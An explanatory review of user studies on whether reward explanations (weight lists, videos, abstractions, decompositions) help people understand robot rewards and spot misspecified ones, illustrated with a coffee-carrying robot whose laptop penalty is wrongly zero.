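# Do reward explanations help people detect misspecified robot rewards? The evidence from user studies

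## What are a misspecified reward and a reward explanation?

A reward function scores a robot's states or actions. A planning or learning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total score, and the robot carries it out. If the function omits something people care about, or gives it too little weight, the robot can maximise its score and still behave badly. A misspecified reward is a reward function whose highest-scoring behaviour differs from what the person wants.

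A reward explanation is any display meant to tell a person what an agent's reward function is. It can be a list of numbers, a video of the robot at work, a bar chart or a plain sentence. Users who see what the robot is optimising may notice when it is the wrong thing. Testing whether they do requires experiments with human participants.

### The parts of a reward

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its reward function might give a large reward for collecting dirt and a large penalty for falling down the stairs. The balance between the two determines the robot's policy, the rule that picks an action in every state (situation) it can be in. Near the stairs, the best policy may be to take a longer route to the dirt. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the policy. *Reward (Mis)design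 for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard setup, in which the algorithm looks for the policy whose trajectories have the highest total reward on average.

Much of the work on explaining rewards deals with linear ones. A linear reward has features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as distance from a laptop, and each feature has a weight, a number for how much it counts:

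R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Here each φ is the value of a feature and each w is its weight. A trajectory's score is calculated by adding up each feature along the trajectory, multiplying each total by its weight and summing the results. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, point out that the linear form loses no generality, because the features themselves can be arbitrarily complex. But a short list of weights doesn't help a reader who can't tell what the features mean.

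### A robot that carries coffee

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a room. Its user wants it to be quick, to keep the cup away from a laptop and, above all, to keep hot coffee away from people. A linear reward for these preferences gives −1 for every step, −5 for passing close to the laptop and −10 for passing close to a person. The robot has learned the right weights for steps and people, but its laptop weight is 0.

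| | Steps | Passes the laptop? | Total, intended reward | Total, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 6 | Yes | −6 − 5 = −11 | −6 |
| Route B | 9 | No | −9 | −9 |

Higher totals are better. The person wants route B because it scores −9 under their reward, while route A scores −11. The robot's own reward gives route A −6 and route B −9, so it takes route A, carrying coffee past the laptop to save three steps. Knox and colleagues include this symptom among eight sanity checks for reward functions. When people agree that one trajectory is better than another, the reward function should rank the two the same way.

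A wrong weight is not always harmful. If the robot had learned a laptop penalty of 8 instead of 5, route A would total −14 and the robot would take route B, as its user wishes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that anyone who wants a reward only to compute a best policy needs one with the same best policies as the true reward, though its numbers may be quite different. But the best policies have to match wherever the robot goes. If the clear route grows from 9 steps to 12, the intended reward ranks the laptop route first (−11 against −12), while the robot with the penalty of 8 makes an unnecessary detour (−14 against −12).

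A badly wrong weight can also not show in a robot's behaviour. If the original robot, with its laptop weight of 0, is in a room whose 6-step route has no laptop on it, the short route totals −6 and the long one −9 under both rewards. The robot takes the short route, as its user wants, so watching it there would reveal nothing about the laptop weight. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car on an empty highway, which drives at the speed limit and stays in its lane whether its reward favours efficiency or distance from other cars.

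### Where a wrong weight comes from

Sometimes a person writes the reward function. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found that most of the reward functions they tested failed the first three of their checks, including the ranking check.

Robots can also infer weights from people's demonstrations or preferences. The usual method for demonstrations assumes that the person tends to choose high-reward trajectories, though not perfectly, and looks for weights that make the demonstrations probable. In the common version, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(β × total reward), where β represents how consistently the person follows their own reward. To learn from preferences, the robot shows the person two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. The model sets the probability of the answer "B" at exp(R_B)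 / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)). With the coffee robot's numbers, this probability is about 88% under the intended weights and about 5% under the learned weights, so one answer of "B" favours the intended weights by nearly 19 to 1. In the room with no laptop on the route, both sets of weights predict identical answers, so no number of questions about those two routes would distinguish them.

The inference can go wrong because people can't attend to everything at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup, concentrates on keeping it upright, and passes a laptop at varying distances. This person may not care about the laptop, or may care a good deal but have been too focused on the cup, and the demonstrations look the same either way. The paper models this by giving each feature its own β, which represents the person's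 attention to that feature. Attention and weight then enter the probability only as a product, so if attention to the laptop is near zero, every possible laptop weight fits the data equally well. Distance from the laptop is then an underspecified feature, meaning that the demonstrations leave its weight uncertain. A learner that treats inconsistency as indifference will give it a weight near 0, which is one way to end up with the coffee robot.

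Collecting more data doesn't always help, because several reward functions often fit the same data equally well even when the data are infinite (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). A reward learned from preferences can also depend on a feature that merely accompanies the one people care about. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features and noisy answers both make this worse. An agent that optimises such a reward tends to end up in situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward is high and the true reward is low.

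### Six ways to display a reward

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides reward explanations into two groups, each with three types. Feature-space explanations give the reward's features and weights, in full, in part or in summary. Policy-space explanations show behaviour that the reward produces. The paper proposes an experiment but reports no results, so the strengths and weaknesses it describes are expectations.

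| Explanation | What the user would see | Does the laptop error show? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | Step −1, laptop 0, person −10 | Yes, as a 0 |
| Feature subset | Person −10, step −1 | No, the laptop has dropped out |
| Reward abstraction | Step −1, "things to keep clear of" −5 | No |
| Trajectories | A video of route A, perhaps with a worst route past the person | Only if there is a laptop in the way |
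| Policy summary | A few clips of the robot steering round the person | Probably not |
| Reward decomposition | Bars for route A (steps −6, laptop 0, person 0) and route B (steps −9, laptop 0, person 0) | Yes, if the display covers this choice |

The direct reward is the most complete display. Sanneman and Shah expect it to work poorly when there are too many features to hold in mind, when the features mean nothing to a human (common in deep reinforcement learning), or when people understand every number but can't turn the numbers into a plan. Showing only a subset of the features eases the first problem, but it isn't well suited to finding an ignored feature. If the subset is chosen by size of weight, features with a weight of 0 are the first to be left out.

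A reward abstraction merges several features into fewer, broader concepts. Sanneman and Shah intended to define the concepts by hand and fit their weights by regression. If the coffee robot passed laptops and people equally often, a regression would give the merged feature a weight of −5, halfway between 0 and −10. This is also the laptop penalty the user had in mind, so the user could agree with everything in the display and still be wrong about the robot.

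Policy-space explanations suit rewards whose features nobody can interpret, but behaviour only narrows the range of possible weights. Narayan describes how to turn a demonstration into a constraint on the weights. If c is the penalty for a step and l is the penalty for passing the laptop, the robot's choice of route A over route B means that −6c − l is at least −9c, so l is at most 3c. A very attentive viewer who could see both routes would therefore learn that the laptop penalty is no larger than the penalty for three steps, but not that it is zero.

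A policy summary is a short selection of an agent's behaviour in states chosen as informative. Under the definition Sanneman and Shah adopt, a state is important when the agent predicts very different future rewards for the best and worst actions there. For the coffee robot, that gap is 10 beside the person and 3 at the fork between routes A and B. The summary therefore shows the person first, and a short one may show nothing else. Since the gaps come from the robot's own predictions, a feature with a weight of 0 can never make a state important. Reward decomposition splits the predicted future reward into parts by type, usually shown as bars. If a route runs past a laptop and the laptop bar is empty, that is a fairly clear clue that the reward ignores laptops. However, Sanneman and Shah planned to pick the states for these bars by a similar importance rule, so people might never see that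 clue.

Merker and colleagues use a display that differs slightly from the six. Their robot names the feature it is unsure about, in sentences such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." This is a feature-space explanation, but the user learns only which weight is uncertain, not its value.

### Understanding a reward and fixing it are different tasks

After showing someone one of these displays, a researcher can test five things. Comprehension means knowing the features and their weights (step −1, laptop 0, person −10). Prediction means saying what the robot will do (here, take route A). Detection means noticing that the reward is wrong, localisation means identifying the laptop weight as the error, and repair means supplying input that corrects it. Most studies measure comprehension or prediction. Few researchers plant an error and ask people to find it, so it matters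 a lot whether success at the first two tasks carries over to the other three.

A person who understands a robot's reward may still be unable to predict its behaviour, because working out a route from the weights is a planning problem. Anyone can do this when there are only two routes, but nobody can do it by eye in a cluttered kitchen. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, ran a human-subject experiment on measures of agreement between a person's reward and an agent's. A factor analysis separated the measures into two components, one for features and weights and one for behaviour. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They argue that guessing an agent's next action is a different skill from recognising the reward it pursues over time, and only one of the four explanation types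 they tested got people clearly above chance at recognising the reward. A user can also predict behaviour correctly without understanding the reward. In the room with no laptop on the route, a user who is wrongly certain that the robot avoids laptops will still predict every move correctly.

Detecting a misspecified reward requires comparing it with what the user wants, but predicting the robot's behavior doesn't. A user may correctly predict that the robot will take route A and see no problem with it because they forgot about the laptop. There is evidence outside robotics that people can predict a model's output well and still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. People who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients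 were best at predicting its output. Yet people who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's inflated prices for odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference nearly disappeared in a follow-up experiment that added text flagging the odd apartments, which suggests that the extra detail had kept people from noticing what was unusual about them. Because a price model is not a robot's objective, these results are only a reason for caution about reward explanations.

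A user who objects to route A can't tell from the route alone what is wrong with the reward. The laptop weight might be 0, but a robot with the correct laptop penalty of 5 and a step cost of 2 would also take route A, because it scores −17 and the other route scores −18. If the user thinks the robot is hurrying and asks for a lower step cost, that will fix the second robot, but the first will still pass the laptop at any step cost above 0.

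A user who correctly identifies the laptop as the problem still has to communicate this to the robot. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the robot may learn from any of these changes. With a cup beside the laptop, none of the models tested could learn from such corrections that the laptop was what mattered, but one could when the correction was to move the laptop instead. The researchers generated the corrections themselves, so this is evidence about learning algorithms, not users. A robot's questions can also fail to reveal what matters to the user. In the model used in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), if the robot tells a person to consider only the laptop, their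 choice between two trajectories that treat it identically gives the robot no information.

People don't have to do the five tasks in order. When a robot works out which feature is in doubt and asks about it by name, the software has already detected and localised the problem, so a participant can repair the reward without ever noticing that anything was wrong.

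## How do researchers measure whether someone understands a reward?

Most papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents report no test on people. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2024) found user studies in 16 of the 74 papers they surveyed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers more papers and reports nearly the same share, 55 of 238. The share looks far lower for explainable AI as a whole, though the surveys chose their papers in different ways. Starting from over 18,000 papers, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% back up a claim of human explainability with human evidence.

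Researchers who run a user study have to decide what to ask participants, and their choice affects who counts as understanding the reward. For example, a participant might see a display of the coffee robot's reward and wrongly conclude that the robot avoids laptops, when its laptop weight is 0. This person would pass some common tests and fail others.

### Four tests and their formulas

Sanneman and Shah proposed a suite of four tests in 2021. In the free-response test, participants describe in their own words how they think the robot makes decisions. The researchers code each answer into a set of features and a set of pairwise rankings, such as "person counts for more than steps". In feature sub-selection, participants get a list of features, only some of which the robot uses. They pick the ones they think are relevant and give them relative weights. Both tests have the same formula:

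score = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

H is the set of features and rankings in the participant's answer, and R is the set of features and rankings in the robot's reward. The formula divides the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one.

The coffee robot uses two features, steps and person, and ranks person above steps, so R has three items. The mistaken participant lists steps, person and laptop, and ranks person above laptop above steps. This answer has six items, made up of three features and three pairwise rankings. It includes all three of the robot's items, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. Other answers would score as follows.

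| Participant's answer | Items shared | Items in either set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person above steps | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Person above laptop above steps | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Steps above person | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Person only | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

Believing in a laptop penalty that doesn't exist lowers the score as much as reversing the robot's priorities, although the two mistakes would lead a user to expect very different behaviour. Rankings also leave out the size of the weights, so two people who rank the features in the same order get the same score even if they should expect different routes. For example, someone who thinks the laptop penalty is 2 should expect the robot to take the short route past the laptop (−8 against −9), while someone who thinks it is 5 should expect the long route (−11 against −9).

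The list in feature sub-selection may also act as a hint. A participant who had forgotten about the laptop will see "laptop" on the list, while the open question gives no such reminder. This matters for research on misspecified rewards because an overlooked feature is often all that is wrong with the reward.

The other two tests are about behaviour. In preference elicitation, participants see several trajectories and choose the one they think is best under the robot's reward:

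PE = |q_H ∩ q_R| / |q_R|

Here q_H is the set of the participant's answers and q_R is the set of correct ones, so PE is the share of questions the participant gets right. The mistaken participant picks route B over route A, which is wrong because A scores higher under the robot's reward. Sanneman and Shah planned to select questions by information gain, choosing those whose answers would narrow down the possible rewards the most. That should avoid wasting questions on rooms where the laptop isn't in the way. The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so a participant who flips a coin between pairs of routes will average 50%.

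In the best-demonstration test, participants produce a trajectory themselves, the best one they can find under the reward they think the robot has. The score is based on regret, which is how much reward the participant's trajectory loses compared with the best one:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*)

R(ξ*) is the total reward of the best trajectory, and R(ξ_H) is the total reward of the participant's trajectory. If the best total is 10 and the participant's is 7, the score is 0.7. But this works only when the best total is positive, and the coffee robot's reward consists entirely of penalties, so its best total is −6. The mistaken participant draws route B, which totals −9, so the regret is 3. Dividing 3 by −6 gives −0.5, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 1.5, which is higher than the 1 for a perfect answer. A longer detour would score even higher. If the best total is 0, the score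 is undefined because the formula divides by that total.

A later version fixes this. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, divide the regret by the gap between the best and worst possible trajectories:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_worst))

If the worst route takes eight steps and passes the person, it totals −18, and the mistaken participant's score is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. The new formula works only if there is a worst route, so the length of routes has to be limited, and the score depends on that limit. If the robot could take 56 steps and pass the person, the worst total would be −66, and the same mistake would score 0.95. Best-demonstration scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare.

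Sanneman and Shah also proposed adding the scores into composites, with equal weight for each test. With FR for free response and FS for feature sub-selection, they are:

F = FR + FS

P = PE + BD

C = F + P

F is the feature-space score, P the policy-space score and C the overall score. Under the original regret formula, a bad enough demonstration could raise both P and C. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) later compared types of explanation using a suite of such tests.

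### Do the tests measure one thing or two?

Sanneman and Shah first divided their tests into feature tests and policy tests by reasoning about them. A factor analysis of four measures of reward alignment in Sanneman's 2023 thesis supports the division. Factor analysis identifies groups of measures whose scores rise and fall together. If one general ability lay behind all four scores, a single component should account for most of the variation they share. Sanneman found two components, which she named feature alignment and policy alignment. *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) identified the same two categories.

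This counts against relying on the overall score C. Someone who knows every weight but can't work out a route could score 2 out of 4, and so could someone who predicts every route but can't name a feature, even though they need different explanations.

Sanneman and colleagues followed this advice in their own 2023 experiments and took one measure from each category. For behaviour, they used the corrected best-demonstration score. For features, they asked participants to rank a fixed set by importance and computed the overlap between their pairwise rankings and the true ones. In a task where people collected coloured samples, these rankings got significantly worse as the explanations lost more information about the reward, but best-demonstration scores showed no significant relationship with information loss. The conclusion about those explanations therefore depends on which measure is used.

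The ranking score also needs careful interpretation. Someone who orders three features at random will average 0.4 rather than 0 across the six possible orders, so a score of 0.5 on three features is only slightly better than chance.

Sanneman and colleagues note that researchers can use these measures to compare the robot's reward with the reward a person wants it to have, which measures alignment, or with the reward the person thinks it has, which measures understanding. When the reward is misspecified, the two scores can differ. Suppose a user wants the coffee robot to rank person above laptop above steps. By the overlap formula, the robot's alignment with this user is 0.5, but if the user knows exactly what the robot's reward is, their understanding is 1. The mistaken participant, by contrast, thinks the robot already has the reward they want, so they see nothing to correct. *Towards Improving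 Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer measure of alignment, meaning whether a reward function accurately encodes a person's preferences, which a researcher could apply even if the robot's users have no idea what its reward is.

### Why next-action prediction and ratings are weak tests

A popular alternative is to ask participants what the agent will do next. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with other tests that have right and wrong answers. They argue that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes what people can do, not only whether they like it. The table applies four of their agent-debugging tests to the participant who thinks the coffee robot avoids laptops.

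| Test | A question about the coffee robot | Does it expose the mistake? | Limitation noted by Gyevnar and Towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will it move now? | Only at the fork | Can be easy to guess, and explains little about long tasks |
| Sub-goal | Which side of the room is it heading for? | Only near the fork | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Goal | Which of these rewards did it train on? | Yes, if the list includes one with a laptop penalty | Needs several rewards and an agent for each |
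| Counterfactual | What change to the room would alter its route? | Yes, if the participant says "move the laptop" | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |

If a researcher asks about the next action in 20 situations and the laptop affects the choice in only one, the mistaken participant can still score 95%. A researcher who samples situations from ordinary operation will mostly get easy ones, so picking them more carefully would help. Gyevnar and Towers add that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone could read many explanations of single actions and still not see what the actions are for.

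The counterfactual question is harder to pass by luck. Moving the laptop would not change the coffee robot's route, but making the short route four steps longer would, because it would then total −10 and the other route −9. A person who gives the second answer shows that they know what the robot is trading off. Goal identification, which Towers and colleagues later used, is also a direct test of reward understanding. However, participants choose from four options, so they may recognise the right reward without being able to come up with it alone, and those who guess will be right a quarter of the time.

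Each test can also fairly assess only some kinds of explanation. Gyevnar and Towers note that if a display states the agent's next action, researchers learn nothing by asking people to predict that action. Feature tests have the same problem, since anyone who has just read "step −1, laptop 0, person −10" can score 1 on feature sub-selection by copying it, whether or not they know which way the robot will go. A study that compares a list of weights with a set of videos, and then asks only about weights, favors the list.

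A more basic problem with ratings is that they measure people's opinions of an explanation, such as whether it was clear or satisfying, rather than their understanding of the reward. Gyevnar and Towers also warn that ratings may be sensitive to the choice of participants and the wording of questions. They still recommend collecting ratings, so that researchers can check whether people who feel they understand really do. In the experiment by Towers and colleagues, self-rated understanding did not correlate with accuracy.

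Ratings make more sense for measuring workload, the effort a task demands, because participants can report their own effort well. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), six questions that people answer after a task. Response time is an objective but very noisy substitute.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a control group that sees no explanation. Someone who knows nothing about the coffee robot might well guess that it puts people first, laptops second and speed last. This is the same answer the mistaken participant gave, and it scores 0.5 out of 1 for overlap. Without a control group, the researcher might credit the explanation for that score when it had taught people nothing.

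### What would a test of detection need?

Participants can answer all the questions above without considering whether the reward is the right one. To test detection, researchers have to show people both sound and faulty rewards and ask which are faulty. They also have to specify what the robot is supposed to do, perhaps in a brief such as "keep the coffee away from people and laptops, and otherwise be quick". Without this, a participant might object to a reward only because their own preferences differ from the researchers'.

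Including both faulty and sound rewards matters because some people object to nearly everything. Suppose a suspicious participant and a cautious one each judge 10 faulty and 10 sound rewards.

| | Suspicious participant | Cautious participant |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rewards flagged (hit rate) | 9 of 10 (0.9) | 6 of 10 (0.6) |
| Sound rewards flagged (false-alarm rate) | 8 of 10 (0.8) | 1 of 10 (0.1) |
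| Correct judgements | 11 of 20 (55%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| d′ | 0.44 | 1.5 |

If the researchers had shown only the faulty rewards, the suspicious participant would have scored 90% and the cautious one 60%. When sound rewards are included, the cautious participant scores higher. The suspicious participant still catches more errors, but mostly by flagging rewards whether or not they are faulty.

The last row of the table gives d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart:

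d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area below it. The suspicious participant's d′ is z(0.9) − z(0.8) = 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. The cautious participant's d′ is z(0.6) − z(0.1) = 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5.

The formula comes from a model in which each reward seems more or less wrong to the participant, with some random variation, and the participant flags any reward that seems wrong enough. If the impressions of faulty and sound rewards follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, d′ is the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the participant flags faulty and sound rewards equally often. A participant who becomes more willing to flag rewards will have more hits and more false alarms, but under the model their d′ stays the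 same.

A study of reward explanations needs to distinguish people who can detect faulty rewards from people who have become suspicious of all rewards. A display full of warnings and unfamiliar numbers could make people uneasy about every reward they see, and it would seem to work if every reward in the study were faulty.

Twenty judgements are too few to measure one person's ability precisely. With the numbers in the table, the standard error of each d′ is roughly 0.7, so the suspicious participant may be unable to detect errors. Researchers would have to use more rewards or combine results from many participants. They would also need a rule for perfect scores, because z(1) is infinite.

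Researchers can also show participants two agents at once and ask which is better. According to Towers and colleagues, Septon and colleagues (2023) did this with pairs of agents trained on different rewards. Participants can't object to both agents in a pair, so a general tendency to object has no effect. Under the same model, the suspicious participant would choose correctly about 62% of the time and the cautious one about 86%. However, this design is further from ordinary use, because a person who buys a robot sees only one and isn't told that a better one exists.

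Researchers also have to decide which rewards count as faulty. For example, setting a laptop penalty to 8 instead of 5 can be an error or not, depending on which rooms the robot will work in. If all the errors researchers plant are missing features, participants may learn to look for missing features and be worse at spotting a badly sized weight in a real reward.

A hit shows only that the participant objected to a faulty reward, perhaps for the wrong reason. To test localisation, the researcher must ask after each flag which weight is wrong and score that answer separately. A participant guessing among three weights will be right a third of the time.

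## Does showing people the features and weights help?

In their 2021 proposal, Sanneman and Shah predicted that feature-space explanations, such as the direct reward (the full list of features and weights), would give people a better understanding of the reward than policy-space explanations in simple domains. They expected the reverse in complex domains. On this view, people should understand the coffee robot's reward better from its three weights than from a video of the robot at work, but if the reward had thirty features, the video should help more.

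Sanneman and Shah's idea of complexity included how many features a reward has, how hard those features are to interpret, how many states and actions are possible for the robot, and whether a person has other work to do while reading the explanation. They expected other work to lower people's understanding without changing which explanations were best. They planned to test these ideas in settings that ranged from a small grid world to a planning problem with threats and waypoints, which participants would try to solve while monitoring a robot on rocky terrain.

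### Longer rewards are harder to understand

The first results came from Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which compared a broad range of explanations on rewards with different numbers of features. As the number of features rose, people understood the reward less well and had a higher workload. Direct reward information still worked at every level of complexity and ranked first among the explanations, followed by abstractions.

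Participants had a higher workload when they were given full or nearly full information about the reward. When the reward was complex, workload was lower with abstractions, and participants rated them better. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their sizes or the number of participants, so readers can't tell from it how much understanding people gain for the extra effort.

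Feature-space explanations did well on simple rewards, as predicted in 2021. Contrary to the same prediction, policy-space explanations don't seem to have overtaken them as the number of features grew. Longer lists of features were harder to understand, but people still did no better with the other explanations.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, as the previous section explained, people who have just read a list of weights can copy it in a feature test. Some of the direct reward's advantage may come from this, depending on how much the feature tests counted towards the result. Second, varying the number of features doesn't test how well a list works when the features are unreadable, which is a harder case than a long reward. Reading thirty readable features is tedious but possible, whereas a list of even three is useless if people can't understand them.

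### Busy users and teams of robots

Workload depends on the person's situation as well as on the display. Someone may find the coffee robot's weights easy to read at a desk but not take them in while cooking dinner and answering the phone. In her 2023 thesis, Sanneman studied this with experiments that varied the number of features, the number of tasks people had to do at once and the number of agents sharing the work.

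Together, her results suggest the same trade-off between completeness and workload, with abstractions as a promising compromise. They are only indirect evidence about the 2021 prediction that people with other tasks would understand the reward less well. If complete rewards take more effort to read, busy users might understand them less well because they have less effort to spare, but people can also work harder and understand just as much.

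Explanations also don't always add work. Sanneman and colleagues cite earlier studies of AI transparency in which workload fell because people could get information they needed, others in which it rose, and others in which it hardly changed. A list of weights might reduce the work for a user who is trying to understand why the coffee robot keeps brushing past the laptop.

In the experiments on teams, people gave better subjective assessments to scenarios with more agents, a less expected result. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than fewer agents with complicated ones. For example, three robots that each run one errand might be easier to follow than one robot that interleaves all three. But subjective assessments don't establish that people understood the larger teams' rewards better. A user with three robots also has three rewards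 that could be wrong.

### A good abstraction and a bad one can be equally short

Sanneman supports abstractions only if they suit the domain, the context and the user. To see why, suppose a designer has room for only two numbers and so has to merge two of the coffee robot's three features.

Sanneman and colleagues use two quantities that help to compare the options. Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that the groups carry about the original features. Distortion is the mean squared error of someone who tries to predict each reward from its group:

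D = (1/n) Σ (predicted reward − actual reward)²

If the three features come up equally often and the display gives each group its average, the possible displays compare as follows.

| Display | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Step −1, laptop 0, person −10 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Step or laptop −0.5, person −10 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Step −1, laptop or person −5 | 0.92 | 16.67 |
| Anything −3.67 | 0 | 20.22 |

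The two middle displays are equally complex, but one has 100 times the distortion of the other. Merging the laptop with the person is nearly as uninformative as merging everything, though it may seem natural.

To avoid such choices, Sanneman and colleagues generated abstractions automatically with the Information Bottleneck, a method that looks for the grouping with the best balance between information and complexity. It maximises

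I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

where X is the features, Y is the reward and Z is the groups. The first term is how much the groups reveal about the reward, the second is their complexity, and β sets the price of complexity. The method puts things together when their rewards are similar, whether or not people think they belong together. For the coffee robot it would therefore merge steps with the laptop. A user who wants the laptop protected might be surprised to find it among the things that hardly count, so this abstraction could even help to expose the error that the more natural one hides. That is a conjecture, because the experiments didn't include misspecified rewards.

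Sanneman and colleagues tested whether distortion and complexity predict understanding and workload. In the first experiment, each square of a 5×5 grid had a reward between −1 and +1. Participants saw a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. They ranked features by importance, drew the best route they could from a start square to a goal square, and answered the NASA-TLX workload questions.

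Each participant did this for two grids. In the smooth grid, rewards fell steadily with distance from one best square, and in the random grid they followed no pattern. Some heat maps grouped squares by reward. Others grouped squares only by row or column, so these maps were just as complex but much worse at predicting the reward. This let the researchers separate the effects of distortion from those of complexity. The analysis includes 45 of the 51 people who finished.

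A second experiment used colours instead of squares. It had 47 participants, 45 of whom were included in the analysis. The reward changed either smoothly or in steps with the amount of blue in a colour, and participants planned a route through a grid of coloured samples. The table gives the Spearman correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another increases.

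| Reward | Ranking score with distortion | Route score with distortion | Workload with complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Smooth colours | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Stepped colours | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Less accurate abstractions went with worse rankings in all four cases. The link between complexity and workload was weaker and was significant in only one case. It became significant in both experiments when the researchers combined the results for the two rewards and accounted for some people reporting a higher workload than others. In the grids, each extra bit of complexity added about 34 points to a baseline workload of 80.

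People can understand a reward poorly even when the correlation is strong. For the combined grid data, the fitted lines at zero distortion give a ranking score of 0.35 out of a maximum of 1 and a route score of 1.02, which is about perfect. With a fully accurate heat map, people could draw close to the best route even though their rankings overlapped little with the true ones. At a distortion of 0.2, near the top of the range, the expected route score is about 0.58.

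The routes are the more important measure for predicting a robot's behaviour, and in the colour experiment they had no clear relation to distortion. Sanneman and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that some people guessed the best route even when their heat map was completely uninformative. The other is that the heat map in the grid experiment covered the squares people had to cross, while in the colour experiment it was separate from the task, so people had to work out what each sample was worth before they could plan. If the second explanation is right, lists of weights should have the same problem, because "Laptop 0" is also separate from the room, and the user has to work out where the laptop is and which routes go past it.

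The correlations with rankings were also stronger for smooth rewards than for irregular ones in both experiments, which the researchers take as some evidence that smooth rewards suit abstraction better. They built every abstraction from exact knowledge of the reward. They expect their exact method to be considerably slower in larger domains, so a kitchen robot would need an approximation.

### Can people without AI training read a reward table?

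The most recent evidence on complete rewards comes from *Goals vs. Rewards* (2025), in which Rani, Booth and Sreedharan asked whether people find it easier to work with a reward or with a goal, meaning a list of facts that should be true when the robot finishes. They expected goals to be easier, since people talk about goals every day.

They used three small tasks in which nothing happens by chance. A robot moves a suitcase around a workspace, a robot arm stacks blocks, and a self-driving car delivers a passenger without running out of battery. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, one of which was to end the task. The reward was a table of scores with an entry for each pair of fact and action, so it had between 24 and 35 entries. When the robot takes an action, it earns the total of that action's entries for all the facts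 that are true at the time:

R(s, a) = Σ R(f, a), summed over every fact f that is true in state s

For example, a table might give 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Participants first watched a demonstration in which the scores added up as the robot acted, so they had some training in reading the table.

In the prediction test, 15 people chose which of three videos matched a goal or a reward. Each person did this for all three tasks, which gave 45 answers for goals and 45 for rewards. People got 42 right with goals (93.33%) and 41 with rewards (91.11%), both far above the 33% expected from guessing. Rewards were not much harder to read either. On a scale from 0 to 20, participants rated the mental demand at 6.27 for goals and 7.04 for rewards, and neither this difference nor the difference in time was significant. They rated effort slightly but significantly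 higher for rewards. Still, 86.67% of people found goals easier for predicting behaviour, and 80% found them more intuitive.

So a person can dislike a format and still read it correctly. However, choosing among three videos is easier than predicting what the robot will do. A participant only has to reject two videos, perhaps because the suitcase ends up in the wrong place, without planning anything. The 15 "non-experts" in this part of the study also had fairly varied backgrounds. Nine had taken a computer science course and four an AI course.

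### Writing a reward is much harder than reading one

Rani and colleagues gave another 15 people the reverse task. They watched a video of the robot and had to specify a goal and a reward that would make it behave that way. To check a reward, the researchers used an algorithm to compute the best behaviour under the participant's scores and compared it with the video.

| Task | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
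|---|---|---|
| Choose the matching video | 42 of 45 (93.33%) | 41 of 45 (91.11%) |
| Write a specification | 8 of 45 (17.78%) | 21 of 45 (46.67%) |
| Write one after clearer videos | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | 10 of 15 (66.67%) |
| Write one for navigation only, scoring facts without actions | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | 10 of 15 (66.67%) |

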